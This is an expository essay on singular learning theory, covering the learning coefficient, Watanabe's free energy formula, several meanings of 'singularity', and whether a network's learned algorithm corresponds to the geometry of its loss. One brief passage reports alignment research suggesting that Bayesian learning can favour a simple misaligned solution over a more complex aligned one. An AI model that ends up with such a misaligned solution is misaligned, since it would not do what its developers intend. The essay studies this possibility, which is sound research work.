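# What it means for learned algorithms to correspond to singularities of the loss

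## Background: singular models and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with students and collaborators since the late 1990s. The classical theorems of statistics exclude such models by assumption, and Watanabe proved replacements using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Some researchers now draw on the theory to propose that the algorithm a network has learned corresponds to a singularity of its loss function. What that could mean depends on what the theory proves and on which of the literature's several senses of "singularity" is intended.

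### Parameters, functions and loss

A model with d parameters has a parameter space W, a bounded region of d-dimensional space. Each point w in W is one setting of all the weights and determines a distribution p(y|x,w), which gives the probability of each output y given an input x. For a network that outputs a number, the convention is to add Gaussian noise to the output, so w in effect determines an ordinary function of x. The parameter-function map sends w to this function or distribution.

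The data come from an unknown true distribution q(x,y). On n examples the training loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w),

and the population loss L(w) is the average of L_n(w) over all possible datasets. This form covers both mean squared error and cross-entropy, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, point out. Subtracting the minimum value of L leaves the excess loss K(w), which is never negative. If some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly (statisticians then call the truth realisable), K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the zero set.

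Two small models illustrate most of what follows. The first has one weight and predicts y = w²x. The second predicts y = abx and is a network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, where b is the weight into the unit and a is the weight out of it. Suppose the true relation is y = θx plus noise. With suitably scaled inputs, K is the squared error in the slope, so K = (w² − θ)² for the first model and K = (ab − θ)² for the second. When θ = 1, K is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 for the first model, and along the hyperbola ab = 1 for the second. When θ = 0, K is zero only at w = 0 for the first model, and on both coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, for the second.

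### When a model is singular

Lau and colleagues, following Watanabe, call a model regular if its parameter-function map is one-to-one and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter, and singular otherwise. The (i, j) entry of the Fisher information matrix I(w) is the expected product of the derivatives of log p with respect to the ith and jth parameters. The matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameter moves. For a direction v, vᵀI(w)v is zero exactly when a small step along v leaves the distribution unchanged to first order. Since vᵀI(w)v is never negative, the matrix is positive definite exactly when it is invertible. At a true parameter, it equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of K's second derivatives. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses this fact to connect the statistics to the shape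 of the loss.

In the two-weight model, a step in the direction (a, −b) does not change the product ab to first order, so the Fisher matrix is nowhere invertible. Real networks also have non-invertible Fisher matrices, for a similar reason. Many of them use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, gave this example to his interviewer, Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, but said it was the uninteresting part. A symmetry that exists at every parameter could be divided out, leaving a smaller and better-behaved model. Murfet cares about the degeneracies that only some parameters have. For instance, when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming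 weights can take any values without changing the network's function.

Models are commonly singular because they have hidden parts. In the introductory chapter of *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, Watanabe (2009) lists hierarchical layers, hidden variables, collections of modules and grammatical structures as features that make models singular.

Classical theory requires I(w*) to be invertible because it approximates K near its minimum w* by the quadratic ½(w − w*)ᵀI(w*)(w − w*). The posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data, then approaches a Gaussian with covariance I(w*)⁻¹/n. If I(w*) has no inverse, this Gaussian does not exist. Sometimes one can fix this by dropping the parameters that have no effect and treating the rest as a regular model. But Watanabe (2024) writes that, in general, no quadratic approximation works for models with hierarchical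 structure or latent variables.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's alternative is to measure how much of the parameter space does almost as well as the minimum. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no parameter does better. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

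for some constant c > 0, a positive rational number λ and a positive whole number m. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which geometers call the real log canonical threshold; m is the multiplicity, and equals 1 in the simplest cases. That the law always takes this form for analytic losses follows from resolution of singularities, a theorem about changes of variables.

In simple cases, λ can be calculated directly. For K = x², the condition K < ε means |x| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For K = x⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For K = x² + y², the condition describes a disc of radius ε^(1/2) and area πε, so λ = 1. A lower λ means that a larger region around the minimum satisfies K < ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.0001, for example, the interval is 0.02 long for x² and 0.2 long for x⁴.

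Both one-variable cases occur in the model y = w²x. When the true slope is 1, K is close to 4(w − 1)² near w = 1, so λ = 1/2. When the true slope is 0, K = w⁴ and λ = 1/4. Only the data differ between the two cases, so λ depends on the data as well as the architecture.

If a minimum has an invertible Hessian, meaning the data determine all d parameters well, a smooth change of coordinates turns K into a sum of d squares. The set K < ε is then a d-dimensional ball of radius ε^(1/2), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Each well-determined parameter adds 1/2 to λ, and a free parameter adds nothing because it only multiplies the volume by a fixed length. In the interview with Filan, Murfet gives an example with ten variables where the loss is a sum of squares of eight of them, so λ is 4 rather than 5.

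*DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* reads 2λ as an "effective dimension", which need not be a whole number, and uses x⁴ to argue for this. The second derivative of x⁴ is zero at the minimum, so if λ were half the number of directions in which the loss has a positive second derivative, it would be zero, as though the weight had no effect on the function. The weight does have an effect, but a weak one near the minimum. Watanabe (1999) showed in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* that 2λ equals the number of parameters in regular models, while in models such as neural networks it is smaller.

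Lau and colleagues interpret λ in terms of information. Singling out the parameters within tolerance ε takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, so each halving of an already small ε adds about λ bits. That is one bit for x² + y² and a quarter of a bit for x⁴. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which doesn't affect the exponent. By contrast, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature of the loss, making a minimum look sharper or flatter without changing the function the network computes.

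### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters to Bayesian learning because posterior probability depends on volume as well as on fit. Given a prior density φ(w), the posterior density at w is proportional to exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w). The total weight of a region B is the integral of this expression over B, and the free energy F_n(B) is minus the logarithm of that integral. Low free energy means high probability. For a small region around a minimum w* that is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the region, and under technical conditions that realisable models satisfy, Watanabe's formula reads

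F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded in probability.

A rough calculation shows where the λ log n term comes from. Factoring exp(−nL_n(w*)) out of the integral gives the first term and leaves roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the region. This integrand is negligible where K is much larger than 1/n and close to 1 where K is smaller than 1/n. The integral is therefore about as large as V(1/n), the volume of parameters with excess loss below 1/n, which the volume law says is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm gives the next two terms. This sketch skips the hard part of the proof, which is controlling the random difference between the training loss and the population loss when the minimum is degenerate. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, with its classical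 penalty of (d/2) log n.

Compare two regions, U and V, whose best parameters compute the same function. These parameters have the same training loss on every dataset, so the terms in n cancel. The ratio of the posterior probability of U to that of V then grows like n raised to the power λ_V − λ_U, apart from lower-order terms. The region with the smaller coefficient eventually has the higher posterior probability, because it contains more parameters that fit almost perfectly.

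A model that predicts y = w²(w − 1)x shows the size of the effect. If the true slope is zero, w = 0 and w = 1 both fit it exactly. K behaves like w⁴ near 0 and like (w − 1)² near 1, so the learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2. With a flat prior, and ignoring sampling noise, the neighbourhood of 0 has about ten times the posterior probability of the neighbourhood of 1 after 10,000 examples. This ratio grows slowly, as the fourth root of the number of examples, and reaches about a hundred after 100 million.

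"At equal loss" has to mean more here than equal population loss. If two regions compute different functions that do equally well on average, the difference nL_n(u) − nL_n(v) is a sum of n random terms with mean zero, and its size is typically of order √n, which is much larger than log n. The comparison holds cleanly when the two functions are the same. Murfet and Troiani (2026) treat this case in *Programs as Singularities*. They warn that the lower-order terms may matter a good deal in their setting, where programs are inferred from examples, so the learning coefficient is only a starting point.

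When the losses differ, the term in n eventually dominates and the region with the lower loss has the greater posterior probability, but a region with a higher loss and a lower coefficient can have the greater probability at smaller n. Suppose one region's loss is higher by 0.01 and its coefficient is lower by 2. Ignoring lower-order terms, that region has the greater posterior probability up to about 1,500 examples, where 0.01n overtakes 2 log n. This analysis concerns Bayesian learning, and extending it to networks trained by gradient descent needs a separate argument.

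### Four things called singular

With these examples at hand, it is possible to separate four uses of the word.

A *model* is singular if its parameter-function map is not one-to-one or its Fisher matrix is not invertible at some parameter. Singularity in this sense is a property of the whole family of distributions and implies little about any particular solution. For example, the model y = w²x is singular because w and −w give the same function, but when the true slope is 1, both minima of the loss, w = 1 and w = −1, are ordinary quadratic minima.

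A minimum of the loss is singular, or degenerate, if its Hessian is not invertible. Watanabe and Amari use "singularities" in this sense in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, for places in parameter space where the Fisher information matrix degenerates. Murfet and Troiani use the noun more broadly. They define the singularity of a program as the germ of the loss at that program's parameter, meaning the loss function restricted to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the parameter. Such a singularity can be nondegenerate, so even a perfectly quadratic minimum counts.

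The *zero set* has a singular point wherever it is not smooth, such as at a corner, a cusp or a crossing. If K(x, y) = x², every point on the line x = 0 is a degenerate minimum because K does not depend on y, but the line is smooth and so has no singular points. In the two-weight model with true slope 0, K = a²b², and the zero set is the pair of axes, which is not smooth at the origin, where they cross.

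| Excess loss | Hessian at the origin | Zero set | λ at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | invertible | a single point | 1 |
| x², with y free | not invertible | a smooth line | 1/2 |
| x⁴, one variable | not invertible | a single point | 1/4 |
| x²y² | not invertible | two lines that cross | 1/2 (with m = 2) |

The zero set of K does not determine λ, because λ also depends on how fast K rises away from that set. For example, the one-variable functions x² and x⁴ both vanish only at 0 but have different values of λ.

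Finally, the *set of functions that the model can represent* may itself have points where it is not smooth. Consider a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. It can represent exactly the 2×2 matrices whose determinant is zero. These form a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of all 2×2 matrices. The surface is smooth everywhere except at the zero matrix, where it comes to a point like the tip of a cone. A model can be singular in parameter space, the previous sense, without being singular in function space. For example, the model y = abx can represent every slope, so its set of functions is a smooth line, although its zero set for slope 0 has a crossing.

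### Watanabe's sentence and its reception

The idea of a correspondence goes back to Watanabe's 2009 book. Its *Preface* (2009) lists mixtures of distributions, neural networks, hidden Markov models and stochastic context-free grammars among singular models, and says that in such models "knowledge to be discovered from examples corresponds to a singularity". The same sentence gives this as the reason a theory of learning in these models had been hard to develop. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* quotes a longer wording from the same book, in which "the knowledge or grammar to be discovered corresponds to singularities in general".

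Neither version is a theorem. The *Preface* goes on to announce four main results, none of which is about knowledge or grammar. They concern the form of the likelihood ratio, the asymptotics of the evidence, relations between training and generalisation errors in Bayesian prediction, and the same errors for single-point estimates.

A standard kind of example suggests what the remark most plausibly meant. Suppose someone fits a mixture of two bell curves, (1 − a)N(0,1) + aN(b,1), to data that come from the single curve N(0,1). The model matches the truth if the second curve has weight zero (a = 0), whatever its position b, or if it sits on top of the first (b = 0), whatever its weight a. The parameters that match the truth, called the zero set, therefore form two lines that meet where both a and b are zero. Discovering that the data contain only one group places the learner on this degenerate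 part of parameter space, where the classical theory fails. But the discovery holds along both lines and not just where they meet, so "a singularity" in this example fits the whole degenerate zero set better than its one non-smooth point. Watanabe writes something closer to this on his web page, *singular learning theory*, where he says that in deep learning a statistical submodel corresponds to an algebraic variety in parameter space, which is a whole set of parameters. What the learner discovers in the mixture is a fact about the true distribution, not about the procedure by which a machine computes its answers.

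Researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, took up the theory in 2023. Murfet recalls in the interview that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had asked him whether it was relevant to alignment, and that he first said no. By the middle of 2023 he had changed his mind and sketched how the shifts of posterior probability between regions might help explain how structure forms in a network during training, by analogy with developmental biology. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others built a research programme on this idea and called it developmental interpretability. Filan remembers that within that year the theory went from one acquaintance's odd mathematical interest to something everybody in the field was talking about.

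Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the learning coefficient λ by sampling parameters near a trained network, and checked it against known values in linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the free energy formula to alignment. They suppose that one region of parameter space holds a simple but misaligned solution and another holds a more complex, aligned one, and observe that the posterior can favour the misaligned region even when its loss is higher.

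Watanabe related singularities to knowledge or grammar in the data, while Murfet and Troiani later related them to programs. They describe a "structure preserving map from programs to singularities", which they work out for Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. On their account, two programs that give the same outputs can correspond to singularities with different geometry.

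## What is being matched, and four readings of "corresponds"

A correspondence between algorithms and singularities needs a rule for when two algorithms count as the same and another for when two singularities do. For example, reordering a network's hidden units gives a different list of weights. Whether the reordered network has the same singularity and runs the same algorithm depends on which differences the rules ignore. Mathematicians have several workable rules for singularities, but no rule for algorithms is generally accepted.

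### When two singularities are the same

The geometric side of the match is the germ of the excess loss K at a parameter. Suppose K₁ has a minimum of zero at w₁ and K₂ has a minimum of zero at w₂. Geometers usually treat the two germs as equivalent if a smooth change of coordinates turns one function into the other. This means that a smooth map φ with a smooth inverse takes a neighbourhood of w₁ onto a neighbourhood of w₂, with φ(w₁) = w₂ and K₁(w) = K₂(φ(w)) throughout.

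For example, the model y = w²x with true slope 1 has excess loss (w² − 1)². We can use u = w² − 1 as a coordinate near w = 1 because its derivative there is 2, which is nonzero. The excess loss in that coordinate is u², so its germ at w = 1 is equivalent to that of the model y = wx, whose excess loss is (w − 1)².

One can also be stricter and keep the coordinates labelled, so that two germs match only if their Taylor coefficients agree weight by weight. Murfet and Troiani use a looser relation, calling two functions comparable near a point if each is at most a constant multiple of the other there. They use it because they study a polynomial in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is harder to expand. They show that comparable functions have the same learning coefficient and that their second derivatives vanish in the same directions.

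Whichever rule one adopts, the germ depends on the architecture, the true function and the distribution of inputs as well as the weights. In the Turing machine setting, Murfet and Troiani list choices including the universal machine that runs the program, the method of making its execution smooth, the number of steps allowed, and a small constant that keeps probabilities away from zero.

### When two algorithms are the same

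An algorithm is more specific than the function it computes but less specific than the text of a program that implements it. Someone can sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item, or by sorting each half and merging the results. These are different algorithms for the same function. Renaming the variables in either program changes the text but not the algorithm. A natural definition of an algorithm is a class of equivalent programs, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no suitable equivalence relation exists.

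An equivalence relation for "the same algorithm" would be hard to find. It would have to be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Judgements about algorithms aren't transitive, because a programmer can turn one sorting procedure into another through a series of edits, each too small to count as a new algorithm. These judgements also depend on purpose. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor can use repeated subtraction or division with remainder, and the difference matters a great deal to someone measuring running time but hardly at all to someone proving that the method works.

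Computer scientists have proposed criteria for particular settings. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) calls two algorithms equivalent if they "behave the same way in all possible situations", and requires them to share their states, initial states, vocabulary and labels. Under this strict criterion, two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are different algorithms. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, the records of what happens when a program runs. Under this definition, two differently written programs for the identity function on truth values, one of them f(x) = x, express the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) approaches the question with a metric, a numerical measure of distance.

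None of these criteria transfers easily to neural networks. Every network with a given architecture performs the same sequence of multiplications, additions and nonlinearities, so if a trace records only the operations, all these networks count as running the same algorithm. If it also records the numbers, almost any two count as running different ones. The distinctions that interest researchers require a description less detailed than the full arithmetic but more detailed than the input-output function. For example, a network can do clock arithmetic by storing the answer to every sum, or by representing each number as an angle and adding the angles, and only a description at that intermediate level would count these as two algorithms. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned programs to often behave like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics, so a large network may not have a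 single well-defined algorithm.

Continuous weights add a further difficulty. Consider the contrived model

y = w x² + (1 − w)|x|.

Suppose a model has a parameter w, and that it squares its input at w = 1 and takes the absolute value at w = 0. Suppose also that the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1, where the two operations agree, and that every value of w gives the right answer. Then w can move from 1 to 0 without changing the outputs, and there is no natural point at which the algorithm switches. So if we divide parameter space into one region for each algorithm, we can't use the outputs to decide where the boundaries go.

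Singularities are appealing partly because they can pick out sharply defined sets within a continuous space, such as the parameters at which a unit's outgoing weights are exactly zero and the network computes the same function as a smaller one. But the geometry does not always provide a boundary either. In the model above, the excess loss is zero for every w, so its germ is the same at both ends and everywhere between.

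### The four readings

Suppose we have a criterion for algorithms and we take germs up to smooth change of coordinates. Then "corresponds" can mean at least four things, one of which splits into two separate claims.

| Reading | What it states | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match | Two solutions have the same algorithm exactly when they have the same germ | Two algorithms with one germ, or one algorithm with two germs |
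| Supervenience: the germ fixes the algorithm | The same germ always means the same algorithm | Two algorithms with one germ |
| Supervenience: the algorithm fixes the germ | The same algorithm always means the same germ | One algorithm with two germs |
| Structure-preserving map | Certain named features of a program always produce certain named features of its germ | A program with the feature whose germ lacks the matching feature |
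| Heuristic correlation | Among networks that people actually train, some measurement of the germ tends to vary with the mechanism | No association in a representative sample |

Each direction of supervenience supports a different inference. If the germ fixes the algorithm, an investigator can conclude that two networks with the same geometry work in the same way. If instead the algorithm fixes the germ, different geometry implies that the networks work differently. A researcher who infers a new mechanism from a change in the learning coefficient during training is relying on this second principle, with the data and architecture held fixed. The principle does not support inferring from an unchanged coefficient that the mechanism is unchanged.

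The claim that there is a structure-preserving map is weaker than either. The map need not capture every feature of a program, and two different programs may share a germ. It also works in one direction only. Even if error correction in a program always produces a certain kind of flatness, it would take a separate proof to show that flatness of that kind always comes from error correction.

Murfet and Troiani assert this third reading. They want the map from programs to singularities to be a homomorphism, by which they mean that the internal structure of a program should be reflected in the geometry near its code. In algebra the word usually has a narrower meaning, a map that carries specified operations on one side to specified operations on the other. Since no general formal definition of a program's "internal structure" exists, they offer as evidence examples of particular kinds of structure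 and their geometric effects. One example is a program that corrects errors as it runs, for which many low-order terms of the Taylor series vanish.

They also say they make no claim, "explicitly or implicitly, that this homomorphism is unique". This disclaimer concerns the map itself, since a different universal machine would give a different map. Whether a given map sends different programs to different germs is a separate question, on which they say in the abstract only that two algorithms with the same predictive function *can* have singularities with different geometries.

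In their conclusion they go further and hypothesise that a Turing machine's internal workings are "encoded" in the shape of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that the same may hold for neural networks, and that one might recover this structure from data. If "encoded" means that one could recover the whole structure from the germ, this is the claim that the germ fixes the algorithm. A weaker sense, in which the germ carries some information about the structure, fits their results better. They are also cautious about the opposite question, whether everything in the geometry has a computational meaning. They can formally answer yes for the geometry that their polynomial shares with the loss, because every Taylor coefficient of the polynomial can be interpreted in terms of errors in the computation, but they suspect that this answer is too strong.

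Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state the programme for neural networks differently. They describe structure as flowing from the training data, through the geometry of the loss landscape and the training process, into the model. They build on what George Wang and colleagues called the "S4 correspondence". In a diagram caption, they write that structure in data "determines internal structure in models and thus generalisation". This is a causal claim about a whole landscape and the path training takes across it, whereas both forms of supervenience concern the germ at a single solution.

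Taken strictly, "determines" also conflicts with what the same paper argues a page later, that a training distribution often fails to specify a unique solution and that equally good solutions may solve the problem in qualitatively different ways. So the data only partly determine the internal structure, and the training process has to determine the rest. The paper comes closer to the heuristic reading when it turns to evidence from trained networks. It reports that researchers have found singular learning theory "a useful guide" in deep learning, although most of the theory's theorems concern Bayesian inference.

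None of these authors claims a one-to-one match. Watanabe's remark that knowledge to be discovered corresponds to a singularity could suggest one out of context, but he attaches no theorem establishing one. A one-to-one match is still worth testing, because the counterexamples also show which direction of supervenience fails and under what conditions.

### All ordinary minima look alike

The first difficulty comes from the Morse lemma, which implies that if the Hessian of K at a minimum is invertible, some smooth change of coordinates turns K into a sum of squares, u₁² + … + u_d², where d is the number of parameters. All nondegenerate minima of the same dimension therefore have the same germ.

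To prove this for a minimum, we place the minimum at the origin. Since K and its first derivatives vanish there, Taylor's theorem gives K(w) = wᵀB(w)w, where B(w) is a symmetric matrix that depends smoothly on w and equals half the Hessian at the origin. Near the origin B(w) is positive definite, so it has a smooth positive square root C(w). If we define u = C(w)w, then K = uᵀu. The derivative of u at the origin is C(0), which is invertible, so u is a valid set of coordinates.

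So the germ at such a minimum does not determine the function, let alone the algorithm. If we fit the line y = ax + b to data from y = 3x + 1, and then to data from y = −x + 7, using inputs with mean zero and variance one, the excess losses are (a − 3)² + (b − 1)² and (a + 1)² + (b − 7)². Shifting the parameters to move one minimum onto the other makes the two losses identical.

A defender could object that the comparison should hold the architecture and data fixed. This does not help in general. Add a term to the earlier model:

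y = w x² + (1 − w)|x| + w(1 − w)x.

Let the inputs −1, 0 and 1 be equally likely, and let the correct output be 1 for −1 and 1, and 0 for 0. The error on input x is w(1 − w)x, so the mean squared error is (2/3)w²(1 − w)². This is zero only at w = 0 and w = 1, and both minima are nondegenerate. Replacing w by 1 − w exchanges the two germs exactly. The model computes the absolute value of its input at one minimum and the square at the other, so an input of 2 gives 2 at the first and 4 at the second. This architecture, trained on this dataset, therefore has two solutions that have the same germ but generalise differently.

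The usual reply is that trained networks are rarely nondegenerate. In ReLU networks, a minimum is always degenerate if some hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, because the rescaling symmetry gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue there. For programs, Murfet and Troiani claim that typical Turing machine codes are highly degenerate. The Morse lemma as stated does not apply to degenerate critical points.

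But degeneracy alone doesn't make a germ informative. An extension of the Morse lemma, the splitting lemma, covers the degenerate case. If the Hessian has rank r, one can choose coordinates in which

K = u₁² + … + u_r² + g(v₁, …, v_{d−r}),

where g has no terms of second order or lower. The r well-determined directions contribute only their number. Anything further that the germ could reveal about the mechanism has to be in the remainder g.

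Sometimes g is zero. In the two-weight model y = abx with true slope 1, K equals u² in suitable coordinates near every point of the hyperbola ab = 1 and does not depend on the other coordinate, so all these minima are degenerate and have the same germ. The same happens in a larger network whenever the zero set is smooth and K rises quadratically in every direction away from it. The values of d and r then determine the germ completely. ReLU units have a rescaling symmetry whatever they compute, so the degeneracy it produces does not distinguish one mechanism from another. To answer this objection, a defender of the correspondence needs degeneracy that varies with the mechanism.

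### Unused weights

Supervenience also fails in the other direction, because the same algorithm can have different germs. Adding a second weight v to the model y = wx leaves the algorithm unchanged if the computation never reads v. With true slope 1, the excess loss is still (w − 1)², but it is now a function on a plane instead of a line. No smooth invertible map takes a piece of a line onto a piece of a plane, so the germ has changed.

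The learning coefficient, by contrast, equals 1/2 both before and after the addition. This suggests ignoring any direction in which the loss is constant when matching germs. More exactly, two germs count as the same if adding enough idle variables to each makes them equivalent. This removes the extra weight and also allows comparison between networks of different sizes.

Discarding free directions doesn't remove every component that contributes nothing to the answer. Take y = abx again, now with true slope 0, so that K = a²b². At a = 0, b = 1, the coordinate u = ab gives K = u² with the other direction free, and discarding that direction leaves u². The origin has no free direction, because K depends on both weights and its zero set is a pair of crossing lines. At both points the model computes the zero function and the hidden unit has no influence on the output, but the germs still differ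 after free directions are discarded.

Whether this counts against supervenience depends on when two networks count as running the same algorithm. At a = 0, b = 1, the hidden unit passes its input on and the output weight multiplies it by zero. At the origin, the hidden unit outputs zero. A criterion that compares every intermediate value counts these as different algorithms. One that ignores steps with no effect on the output counts them as the same algorithm, which then has two germs even with the architecture and data fixed. The second criterion is closer to how people usually talk about what a network has learned, since it doesn't distinguish algorithms by what happens in units that don't affect the output.

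Discarding unused directions also loses information about program length. Murfet and Troiani observe that unused bits in a program's code will often show up as degeneracy, which links the learning coefficient to program length in many versions of their setting. In a parameter space of fixed size, the number of unused directions is a clue to how much of the available code the program needs, so a rule that discards them should at least record how many there were.

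### Changing the data

The last test keeps the network fixed and changes the inputs. It uses the model y = w x² + (1 − w)|x| again, at w = 1, where the model squares its input. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the excess loss is zero for every w. If the input 2, with correct output 4, also occurs with probability p, the model outputs 2 + 2w on it, and the mean squared error becomes 4p(1 − w)². The germ at w = 1 changes from the zero function to an ordinary quadratic minimum, even though the weight is the same and the model still squares its input.

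Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the learning coefficient as a measure of how efficiently the model with given parameters approximates the distribution behind the data. The germ must therefore depend on that distribution, not only on the procedure.

Even a change in how often each input occurs can alter the germ. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs a² on one input, b² on another and ab on a third, and the correct output is always zero. If the inputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the mean squared error is p₁a⁴ + p₂b⁴ + p₃a²b². Rescaling the weights turns this into

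x⁴ + y⁴ + c x²y², with c = p₃/√(p₁p₂).

Except for coincidences between particular values of c, no smooth change of coordinates turns the germ for one value into the germ for another. Changing the input frequencies therefore moves the germ through a continuous family, while the weights, the function and the procedure stay the same. Every germ in the family has a learning coefficient of 1/2.

The looser relation of comparability removes this kind of dependence. If the model can reproduce the true outputs exactly and there are finitely many inputs, K is a weighted average of non-negative errors, one for each input. Changing the weights while keeping them all positive changes K by at most a constant factor in either direction. The old and new functions are therefore comparable, so they have the same learning coefficient and the same flat directions to second order. Which inputs occur at all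 still matters, as the example with the input 2 shows. The argument fails if the model cannot reproduce the true outputs exactly, because moving away from the best parameter may then reduce the error on some inputs while increasing it on others.

A defender can also accept that the germ depends on the data and define algorithms relative to the data too. On this view, a network's algorithm on a dataset is what it does with inputs that can occur, which excludes code that no input ever reaches. Engineers often use "algorithm" this way when they say that a program "really" does something simple on the cases it encounters. The algorithm and the germ then change together when the data change.

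This move has a serious drawback for alignment research. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to study internal structure because networks that do equally well in training may behave differently in new circumstances, and they attribute such differences to the internal algorithms. The squaring and absolute-value solutions are a small example, since they agree on −1, 0 and 1 but disagree on 2. If a definition relative to the data treats them as one algorithm, it hides the difference that these researchers hope to find. If it separates them because their steps differ even on the inputs that occur, then two algorithms share one germ, and the germ again does not determine the algorithm.

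### Keeping the coordinates labelled

The Morse lemma allows any smooth change of coordinates, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to forbid such changes and keep the actual weights as coordinates. The weights have specific meanings. For example, one connects a particular pair of units, and another sets a particular threshold. A Taylor series in the weights therefore shows which of them can compensate for which.

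Some of Murfet and Troiani's evidence depends on these labels. In their setting, up to a factor of two, the Hessian entry for two positions in a program's code is the average over inputs of a product of two counts. Each count is the number of ways an error at one of the positions can spoil the output on that input. If the two positions belong to branches that handle different inputs, the product is always zero, so the Hessian of a program with independent branches splits into separate blocks. But a change of coordinates can make any such Hessian diagonal, whether or not the program has branches, and the blocks are then not evidence of branches. The evidence from error correction is more robust in one respect, because the order at which a Taylor series begins stays the same under every smooth change of coordinates.

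Labels strengthen the correspondence, but one can object that they make it trivial. The architecture, weights and data together determine everything about a network, including its algorithm and its germ. If we add enough of this information to the geometric side, that side will determine the algorithm even though the geometry has contributed nothing.

The objection has force because the labelled germ alone can't always distinguish two solutions. In the line-fitting example, the loss near each minimum is the square of the change in a plus the square of the change in b, whichever line is the true one, so labelling the weights doesn't tell the two cases apart. We also need the values of a and b, which together with the architecture already give the function and the procedure. The same is true of y = w x² + (1 − w)|x| on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, where the loss is zero near both w = 0 and w = 1,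 and only the value of w separates the two solutions.

Saying that a labelled germ "contains" information about its algorithm raises a related problem. The Taylor series of an analytic function at a single point determines the function everywhere on a connected domain. If the loss is analytic, the labelled germ at one solution therefore determines the loss near every other solution. In this sense, the germ at a network that has memorised its training data also contains the geometry of the loss near a network that has learned a general rule.

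One answer is that the weights fix the algorithm, but a person looking at them may learn very little about it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Watanabe's observation that in singular models one cannot tell, by checking the parameter, whether the model has learned what its designer intended. A correspondence would be useful if it provided an easier way to read the mechanism than working through the weights. To be more than a restatement of the network, that method would have to be specified in advance, apply to many programs, and use less information than the full list of weights, architecture and data.

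Murfet and Troiani give an answer of this kind for programs. There are many ways to embed discrete programs in a continuous space, and they write that most will have no deeper relation between the geometry and the program's internal structure, because small changes to the parameters will have no precise connection with meaningful changes to the computation. They regard constructing an embedding that has this connection as the nontrivial contribution of their line of work. The result is therefore not trivial, since the correspondence would fail for most embeddings. But this also makes the result harder to extend to ordinary neural networks. Nobody designed their parameter spaces to have such a connection, so one would have to show that it exists.

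They also show that the geometry depends on the machine that runs the program. A universal machine could recognise part of a program and look up the answer in a table instead of executing that part. The program's code and outputs would be unchanged, but any structure inside the skipped part would disappear from the geometry. Murfet and Troiani take this to mean that internal structure belongs to a program's execution and not to its code. If so, the example does not refute supervenience, because the machine that uses the table carries out a different procedure. But it does mean that a theorem linking a feature of a program to a feature of its germ has to specify the machine, the inputs, and whether the geometric feature survives a change of coordinates.

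## Exact results for neural networks: rank, redundant units and subnetworks

Several theorems describe how the geometry of a neural network's loss, for a fixed architecture, depends on the true function the network has to learn. Most of them concern how many units or dimensions the network uses. Much of this dependence already appears in the two-weight network y = abx.

### A network with two weights

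The zero set of this network is a smooth hyperbola if the true slope is nonzero, and the cross of the two axes if the slope is zero. At every point of either set except the centre of the cross, λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

At the centre, K = a²b², and we can compute the volume directly. Within the square where |a| and |b| are at most 1, K < ε means |ab| < √ε, and this region has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The area shrinks like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ is still 1/2 but m is 2. A slope of zero therefore changes the shape of the zero set and the multiplicity, but not the learning coefficient. For a million examples, the λ log n term in the free energy is about 6.9, and the higher multiplicity lowers the total by log log n, about 2.6.

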